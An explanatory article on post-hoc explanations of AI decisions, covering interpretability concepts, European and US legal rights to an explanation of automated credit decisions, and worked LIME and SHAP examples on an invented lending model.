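# Post-hoc explanations of AI decisions and their limits in complex sociotechnical systems

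## Post-hoc explanations and transparent models

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained AI model's output that a person or another program creates separately from the computation that produced it. It usually does not show how the model works. The alternative is a transparent model, whose workings a person can follow directly. The difference matters most where models help make decisions about individual people, as in lending, medicine and criminal justice.

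When someone applies for a loan, the lender's software turns the application and credit record into input values, called features, such as income, existing debts, number of late payments and age of the oldest account. A model combines these into an output, such as an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate falls below a cutoff. Developers chose a training procedure instead of writing the rule for combining the features themselves. The procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fitted a large file of past loans. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers of neural networks, the layered models behind most recent AI, need to design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

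The model is a black box to the applicant. Computer scientists use that term neutrally. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) note in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that beginners learn to define a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and to ignore its internal workings. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be a black box in a more troubling sense because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Whether a model is a black box therefore depends partly on who is asking. A scoring formula with a dozen weights is a black box to an applicant who never sees the weights, but legible to the analysts who maintain it.

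### Transparency at three levels

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for often calling models interpretable without defining the term. He found that it covered two ideas. Transparency concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation concerns the looser question of what else people can learn from the model.

A model can be transparent as a whole, in its parts, or in the procedure that trained it. Lipton calls the first kind simulatability, meaning that a person should be able to take the applicant's data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, though the limits of human capacity keep that judgement within bounds. Rudin cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take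 two, as a reason to prefer models with few terms. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, can hold a huge number of questions while any one applicant passes through only a few. A loan officer could then retrace a single refusal by hand without understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a prediction.

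Decomposability, or transparency of a model's parts, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, one question in a medical decision tree might pick out the patients with diastolic blood pressure above 150. This requirement rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed features, however simple the arithmetic. People can still misread a decomposable model. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights are easy to read as strengths of association. But Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone reading the vaccination weight alone could draw the wrong conclusion even though every part of the model is visible.

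Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, it is possible to prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on new data. Deep neural networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. Their training methods worked well in practice, but nobody could promise in advance that they would work on a new problem. This kind of transparency is of little direct use to someone refused a loan, but it is more useful to a lender that plans to retrain its model every month.

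Lipton's best-known claim is that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, because a model can be transparent at one level and opaque at another. A linear model with a vast number of features, or a very deep tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network, because no person could work through it. To match the accuracy of deep networks, linear models also often need features that specialists have heavily engineered, while a network can take in nearly raw data whose meaning is plain. In Lipton's own work on clinical records, linear models came close to the performance of a neural network only when they were no longer decomposable. The credit scoring company FICO made the opposite choice. It told users of its software that it trained credit models by logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, and gave interpretability as a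 reason. Its features included debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts, each divided into ranges.

### Explaining after the fact

Lipton describes four common forms of post-hoc explanation, and none of them requires anyone to follow the model's calculations.

The most familiar form of post-hoc explanation is text. Developers can train one model to act and another to explain its actions. Lipton cites a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose moves in a game and a second learned to describe the first model's strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Training rewarded the second model for resembling those explanations, not for describing the first model accurately, so what it produced might be wrong about the moves even if it sounded sensible.

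Visualisations are another form of post-hoc explanation. Researchers at Google altered images step by step to activate chosen units inside an image classifier. Dog faces appeared throughout the images, probably because the training set had included so many animals. Specialists can interpret such pictures as clues to what the network had learned, but the pictures hardly explain why it classified any one image as it did.

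Local explanations explain a single prediction. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour near one case. For the loan, such a method might give a short list of features with a score for each. Counterfactual explanations, which state a change in the inputs that would have altered the outcome, are also local.

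The remaining form is explanation by example. A network that classifies tumours builds an internal representation of each image, and software can use these representations to find the past cases closest to the new one. The doctor learns that this tumour resembles others that proved malignant. Doctors argue the same way when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

People often explain their choices, and nobody takes these explanations as reports of what their neurons did. Lipton notes that people have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that the process by which a person decides may be distinct from the process by which they explain the decision. If human decision-makers count as interpretable, it is in the post-hoc sense. He therefore allows that post-hoc explanations can be useful, and adds that they can accompany an opaque model without any loss of accuracy. But he warns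 that they can also mislead. Admissions officers, for example, have credited their choices to qualities such as leadership or originality when the real pattern was racial or gender discrimination. A developer who tunes explanations until they satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce similarly misleading ones.

### Where mechanistic interpretability belongs

Lipton called his division useful but not absolute, and mechanistic interpretability shows why. This field studies how a trained network's internal computations produce its behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require researchers to work on the model's internals, such as its neurons or intermediate representations, and to support causal claims, typically by altering or switching off a component to see what changes. LIME and SHAP (another popular way of dividing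 a prediction among its inputs) do not qualify, because they identify which inputs matter but not the computations that connect inputs to outputs.

Research on attention shows that the distinction between post-hoc explanation and mechanistic interpretability can be a fine one. Language models contain units called attention heads, which weigh how strongly each word in a text bears on the others. Researchers at first drew these weights as maps and treated the maps as explanations. Others then removed heads one at a time, by setting their outputs to zero, and measured how much the model's performance fell. In BERT, a language model with 144 heads, most heads contributed little, and some with very high attention weights were among those that mattered least. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, class the maps as post-hoc explanation and the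 removals as mechanistic interpretability, although both methods examine the same heads in a model that has already been trained.

Some researchers treat mechanistic interpretability as a third category beside transparent models and post-hoc explanation, though they caution that the categories overlap. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) places it between the other two on a spectrum. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as post-hoc, with good reason. One of the field's main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the first network's internal activity from simpler pieces that people can label. The reconstruction is never exact, so researchers are interpreting an approximation of the model, which is also the standing objection to other post-hoc methods. Barez and colleagues warn that the approximation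 may contain features that the original network lacks. The classification of individual methods also changes over time. Probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to detect a property in a network's internal state, is older than the mechanistic label but is now often included under it, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) observes.

Mechanistic interpretability is therefore post-hoc in its timing, but it shares transparency's aim of showing how the model works. It also requires access to the model's internal activity and the means to intervene on it, which people subject to a decision rarely have. Here, "post-hoc explanation" refers only to the kinds of account that Lipton listed, not to mechanistic interpretability.

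### Faithful, plausible, local, global

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many researchers did not clearly separate the two and sometimes conflated them. Other researchers used "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy" for something close to faithfulness, and "persuasiveness" for plausibility. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the prediction it explains is correct.

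Suppose the lender's letter attributes the refusal to late payments. Most readers would find that plausible. If the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode, the explanation is unfaithful, but readers couldn't tell that from the letter. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Most people would find a faithful account of this method very odd, because a person would add and carry.

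Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also think the claim that a transparent model is inherently interpretable needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, which some researchers had put forward as inherently interpretable. Finally, they want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation that approximates a model must lose some information about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their definitions, including the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees, to judge written descriptions of a network's internal states.

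A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the model's overall behaviour. For a lender's model, "Your debts were too high for your income" is a local explanation, and a ranking of the features that matter most across all applicants is a global one. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that hardly matters on average can decide a particular case. Lipton adds that a local explanation may not hold even for a very similar input, since changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. In a linear model the weights are the same for every case, so local and global explanations differ much less.

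### Words in dispute, and the wider system

Researchers disagree on how to use "interpretable" and "explainable". Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly, and contrasts this with "explaining" a black box using a second model. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) draw a similar distinction in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, treating interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as something a method actively does for a user. Jacovi and Goldberg use the words interchangeably. Standards bodies also differ. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) notes that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency" and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term for both post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable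 components. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI and pairs "transparent" with "accountable".

Here, "transparent" and "inherently interpretable" both describe a model whose workings a person can follow, and "interpretability" covers any attempt to understand a model. Transparency in this sense is a property of the model, so a company that publishes its policies or admits to using AI can still have a black-box model. Post-hoc methods can also explain transparent models. Löfström and colleagues note that they work on decision trees as well as on opaque models.

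These terms all describe a model or an account of one, but a loan refusal involves more than a model. A sociotechnical system is software together with the people, rules, data and organisations through which it takes effect. Selbst and colleagues take the idea from science and technology studies and illustrate it with the risk scores that American courts use before trial. The tool estimates, for example, whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge then decides on release, bail or detention, and may follow the score, depart from it or ignore it, so a promise about the score's fairness may not hold for the decisions. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) counts data sources as part of the technical component, along with hardware, software and the techniques for using them. The lender's sociotechnical system includes the credit bureau that supplied the payment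 record, the clerk who typed in the income, and the manager who set the cutoff. With a different cutoff, the same estimate of repayment could have led to a loan without any change to the model.

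## Why consequential decisions are expected to come with explanations

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on test data, which are past cases kept out of training. Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when test accuracy does not capture what matters once the model is in use. In one of his examples, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a formula that training could optimise. Test data can also differ from the conditions in which the model is used, sometimes because using the model changes those conditions.

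Lipton took an example of this from Caruana and colleagues, who described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. Those patients had died less often in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given asthmatic patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Measuring accuracy on test data could not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same aggressive treatment.

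### What people want explanations for

Finding errors like this one is a job for developers and auditors. They have time and training, so an explanation can be technical, but it has to be faithful to the model. An account that left out the effect of asthma would have hidden the fault. Most explanation software serves developers. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that financial institutions use interpretability mainly to improve their models and support internal development, and much less to inform customers.

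Building trust is a vaguer purpose for explanations. Trust can mean confidence that a model is accurate overall, which test results can provide without any explanation. It can also mean knowing which predictions to rely on, and for that an explanation has to help people tell sound predictions from unsound ones. Even if people find an explanation reassuring, it doesn't help them do this if it makes every prediction look equally reasonable.

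Someone checking for unfairness needs to know whether a protected characteristic, or a proxy for one, affected the outcome. Górski warns that apparently neutral data can bring race or gender into a credit score. A refused applicant might learn from an explanation that her postcode lowered her score, but not that postcodes in her city closely correlate with ethnicity. To find that out, she would also need information about other applicants.

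Doctors, judges and caseworkers often have information that the model lacks. A radiologist who can see which part of a scan raised a tumour score can check whether that part shows an old surgical scar. To help with such checks, an explanation has to be short enough to use at work, and it should show what information the model did not use. It succeeds only if the person makes better decisions with it than without it.

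A person subject to a decision may want to contest it as wrong or to seek recourse, which means changing their circumstances to get a better decision from the same system. An explanation meant for recourse has to name changes within the person's reach. Górski imagines a 55-year-old who learns that the bank would have approved his loan had he been 50 or younger. He cannot change his age, though he might be able to cancel his credit cards. But the fact about his age could be very useful for contesting the decision, because it suggests age discrimination. If the lender told him only what he could change, the explanation would omit his best argument.

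### Where the demand is strongest

These purposes matter most where a decision can do lasting harm. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists such uses of AI in fields that include hiring, schooling, policing, border control, the courts, and decisions about who gets credit or public benefits. The European Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the privacy think tank FPF.

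Organisations already use AI in many of these fields. Górski describes financial institutions as leading adopters, using it for fraud detection, risk management and credit scoring, among other things, although banks often choose simple models that their own staff can follow. Courts worldwide are increasingly adopting AI, according to *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* (Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2026), and its opacity can make it hard for litigants to contest vital evidence. In medicine, EU law gives patients grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations but does not specify what a meaningful explanation requires in a clinic, according to *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026). Consumers also cannot challenge decisions about insurance, job opportunities and housing when they do not know the reasons, according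 to *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a well-known example from welfare, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families. Górski recounts that officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and could offer no further insight.

### The refusal of a ten-euro phone contract

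An Austrian mobile phone company refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known in the court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Her attempt to find out why reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

CK had first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already sent her, which was a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative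 Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about.

That ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her request because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said the company should disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the company should also supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

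There was good reason to check the information CK had received, because it showed that her credit standing was very good, while the profiling actually used had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that a right to information would be worthless if companies could supply false information undetected.

Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused the contract, but producing a credit score can still count as an automated decision, to which the GDPR right to an explanation is tied. The CJEU held in December 2023, in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, that producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, and the ruling rejected the argument that such an agency only supplies a number. The judges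 had suspended CK's case until they had decided this one.

In CK's case the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The court reasoned that the GDPR entitles people to give their views on an automated decision and to contest it, and that they cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The controller (the GDPR's term for the organisation responsible for processing the data) must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough for people to tell what information about them went into the result and how. This duty applies even when the system is complicated.

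The Court said that disclosing the algorithm, whether as a complex mathematical formula or as a detailed description of every step, would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested instead that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not use the term and offered it as one possible answer for this kind of profiling. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the result it had reported to CK and the one it had produced for the phone company.

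Some national courts had asked for less. Górski reports that the Amsterdam appeal court required only the overall weights of the factors across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU's judges, had argued that people should also receive the reasons for their own result. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, overall weights alone seem insufficient, since the right to an explanation now covers the individual result.

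The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires a faithful explanation, so a letter that is merely plausible does not meet it. But the Court did not make the expert's list of comparison scores a general requirement, so a person in CK's position may still be unable to tell whether an explanation is true. She may have to rely on regulators and judges who have access to more information.

The ruling on trade secrets gives them some of that access. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment*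 (2025), the CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute. CK's case therefore went back to Vienna, but the Court's interpretation also binds other national courts.

### Three European rights compared

EU law now contains three overlapping rights to an explanation. They differ mainly in how much of the decision a machine must have made.

| Provision | Trigger | What the person can obtain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
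| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences of the processing | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
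| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer's decision that rests on a high-risk system from Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear account of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The Consumer Credit Directive has the lowest threshold for requiring an explanation. If a loan officer weighs a score against payslips and a conversation with the applicant, the decision may not be solely automated, and it may be unclear whether the officer drew strongly on the score. Neither point matters under the directive, which only requires that the assessment involve automated processing. Górski considers this much clearer than the GDPR, though he adds that nobody has settled what the "logic" of a system includes. It might mean anything from the fact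 that the bank used AI to a full set of equations.

Article 86 comes closest to treating the decision as the product of a sociotechnical system, because it covers the AI's role in the wider procedure. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not provide the same right, and Górski concludes that this rules it out for credit scoring. According to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the article's practical effect may be limited because it remains secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. It could matter more in hiring, where the GDPR right may not cover a recruiter who consults an automated ranking but makes her own decision, and the credit directive does not apply.

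### When Article 86 takes effect

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of the companies that supply and use them. For the systems in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

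Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, Chapter IX, under remedies, according to the *Article 86* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The amended list of exceptions to the general application date, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page, does not include it. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations outside the targeted amendments keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

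It is much less clear that anyone can use the right yet. It depends on the output of a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the law. One reply is that Annex III is already part of the law, so a court could check whether a system is on the list.

Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amended rule also exempts later units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. On a literal reading, an employer that uses a recruitment system today owes applicants nothing under Article 86 before 2 December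 2027, and may owe them nothing afterwards if the system does not change. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in August 2030 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

A court could read the grace period more narrowly. It is evidently meant to spare companies from redesigning products they have already sold, and explaining a decision does not require a redesign. But the wording refers to the whole Regulation, which makes the narrow reading hard to justify. Article 86 probably has little practical force until December 2027, and someone who wants an explanation before then can more safely rely on the GDPR or, for a loan, on the national law that implements the credit directive.

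### Adverse action notices in the United States

American law has required lenders to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, long before machine learning became common in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or says that the applicant can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. The same duty applies whether a clerk or a neural network assessed the application.

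The notice can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against them. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. This tells the applicant much less than the CJEU's suggestion, which is to explain how different data would have changed the result.

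The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, issued circulars on algorithms and these notices in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders cannot use the complexity of their models as an excuse, or pick the nearest reason from the government's sample form if it was not the real one. The circulars interpret existing law, so lenders would still owe specific and accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B if the Bureau withdrew them.

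### Whether technical explanations meet these duties

Several legal scholars and computer scientists doubt that current explanation methods can satisfy such laws. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability. The required properties differed by area, and the methods then available did not fully provide them. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts and practitioners assessed explanations under the GDPR and found them hard to understand and lacking in information.

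Górski goes further and says that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with transparency rules but its customers gain nothing of substance. In his earlier work with colleagues, lawyers looked at texts in which software had highlighted the passages that mattered most to a model's classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to do with the highlighted fragments. He expects a list of weights to be no more useful to a refused borrower. He thinks even full access to source code and training data would not help unless somebody explained how they related to the borrower's own case.

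Górski's alternative is justification. Philosophers of science distinguish how a person reaches a conclusion from the reasons that support it, and Górski thinks the law has always been concerned mainly with the reasons. He compares a bank that uses a credit agency to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the matter. A bank should likewise set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

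*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports part of this argument, since the Court also refused to accept a formula as an explanation. But a justification can be legally sound and still have little to do with why the applicant's score was low. Górski himself mentions COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Courts there accepted that its workings could stay secret when the judge had a separate rationale for the decision. A good justification may therefore keep a bad score from being examined. Górski proposes a broad right to explanation that includes both a technical account and a legal justification. This meets the objection only if the technical account is faithful to how the system produced the score.

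*An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. BEUC has more faith in them and wants explanations under Article 86 to enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Much of this disagreement depends on the technical question of whether anyone can reduce a complex model's treatment of one person to a few sentences that are both understandable and true.

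## How explanations of a single prediction are computed

Suppose a lender's model uses three facts about each applicant: whether they have a steady job (J), whether their debts are low (D) and whether someone will guarantee the loan (G). Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula is

score = 20 + 30J + 20D + 20JD + 15G

and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. The term 20JD adds 20 points only for people who have both a steady job and low debts. This invented model is transparent, so nobody needs a post-hoc explanation of it, but that also means anyone can check such an explanation by hand. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible.

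| Steady job | Low debts | Guarantor | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 | refused |
| no | no | yes | 35 | refused |
| no | yes | no | 40 | refused |
| no | yes | yes | 55 | refused |
| yes | no | no | 50 | refused |
| yes | no | yes | 65 | approved |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | approved |
| yes | yes | yes | 105 | approved |

Ruth has a steady job, high debts and no guarantor. She scores 50, so the lender refuses her. LIME, SHAP and gradient methods would all explain her score with a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides the prediction among the inputs. Counterfactual explanations and anchors take other forms.

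### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method is model-agnostic because it needs only the ability to send inputs to a model and read the outputs.

The software first makes altered copies of Ruth's application, keeping some of her values and changing others. It runs the lender's model on each copy and records the score. Next it gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original. Finally it fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the recorded scores, and the surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

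Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, the sum runs over the copies z, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is often a limit on how many features the surrogate may use.

With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible copies, including the original, so random sampling and a complexity penalty are unnecessary. Suppose each changed feature divides a copy's weight by nine. The best linear surrogate then gives Ruth +32 for her steady job, −38 for her high debts and −15 for having no guarantor. In the real formula, a steady job is worth 30 points to someone with high debts and 50 to someone with low debts. A linear surrogate can use only one number for both cases, and here that number is close to 30 because most of the weight is on copies that keep Ruth's high debts. The surrogate gives Ruth a total of 50.2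 points, which is almost right. It gives her exact opposite, who has no steady job but has low debts and a guarantor, 71.2 points instead of 55. That error barely affects the fit because the opposite case has a weight of only 1/729.

If all eight copies have the same weight, the explanation becomes +40 for the job, −30 for the debts and −15 for the guarantor. The job is now the most important feature, though neither the model nor Ruth has changed. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) reports that the standard software sets the width of the neighbourhood to the square root of 0.75 times the number of features. That is a wide neighbourhood for this model, and it gives about +39 for the job and −31 for the debts. Each set of scores is the best linear fit to its own neighbourhood, and the lender's formula does not determine which neighbourhood is right.

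Numeric inputs such as income also require a choice of ranges. By default, LIME's software for tables divides each input into four ranges that hold equal shares of the data, and it explains the prediction by the range into which the applicant falls. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that if the model is linear and LIME draws many samples, its coefficients are proportional to the model's true weights, and inputs that the model does not use get a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality can be zero. In effect, LIME compares the average value in the applicant's range with the averages in the other ranges. With five ranges, an applicant with a middling income has two ranges above and two below, so the differences can cancel. In one test, going from four ranges to five brought all the coefficients close to zero. For a model trained on wine data, one coefficient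 changed sign as the neighbourhood widened.

Using ranges also means that two people whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their scores differ. A small pay rise that moves someone into the next range can change the explanation completely.

For text, LIME usually removes words, and for images it greys out patches of similar pixels. This limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No single patch accounts for the label, so a list of patches cannot explain it. They also warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. LIME has to draw its copies at random when there are many features, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists instability between repeated runs among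 LIME's known problems. A user who gets two different explanations may not be able to tell whether the model or the method is unstable.

Even a rough approximation can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test cases. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to this dataset that would not help it classify other texts.

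### SHAP

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", divides the difference between a prediction and a reference score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP the features are the players. The calculation starts from the reference score, puts in Ruth's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP takes the average over all possible orders. For feature i, the result is

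φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S have Ruth's values and the rest come from the reference. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the reference is a population in which half the people have a steady job, half have low debts and half have a guarantor, all independently. The average score is 57.5. If Ruth's job comes first, the average rises to 77.5, a gain of 20. If her high debts come first, the average drops to 42.5, and her job then raises it to 57.5, a gain of 15. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the job's contribution is the average of the two gains, +17.5. Her debts lower the score by 15 points if they come before the job and by 20 if they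 come after it, so their contribution is −17.5. The guarantor term doesn't interact with the others, so it contributes −7.5 in every order. The three contributions add up to −7.5, the difference between Ruth's score of 50 and the average of 57.5.

Now suppose the reference is a single applicant who has all three advantages and scores 105. Ruth also has a steady job, so her job gets 0. Her high debts get −40, because she misses both the 20 points for low debts and the 20 points for combining low debts with a steady job. The missing guarantor gets −15. These contributions add up to −55, which is Ruth's score of 50 minus the reference's 105.

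Both sets of scores are correct. The population scores explain why Ruth is slightly below the average applicant, and her job helps her in that comparison because half of the others have none. The other scores explain why she is far below one very strong applicant, and her job makes no difference there because that applicant also has one. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) recommends treating the reference as part of the question. It shows that, when missing values come from a fixed reference population, each feature's score is the average of its scores against the individual members of that population.

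One test of this used a model of loans from the lending site Lending Club and a high-income borrower whom the model would have rejected. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income were each rated 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, they were rated 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was rated highest in both comparisons. A borrower who saw only the first set of ratings would have concluded that income and debts had not mattered.

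American lenders face this choice when they write adverse action notices. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the official commentary on Regulation B gives two example methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. In the invented model, the only people slightly above 60 score 65, and they differ from Ruth only in having a guarantor.

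| Ruth compared with | Reference score | Steady job | High debts | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 57.5 | +17.5 | −17.5 | −7.5 |
| An applicant who barely passed | 65 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| An applicant with all three advantages | 105 | 0 | −40 | −15 |

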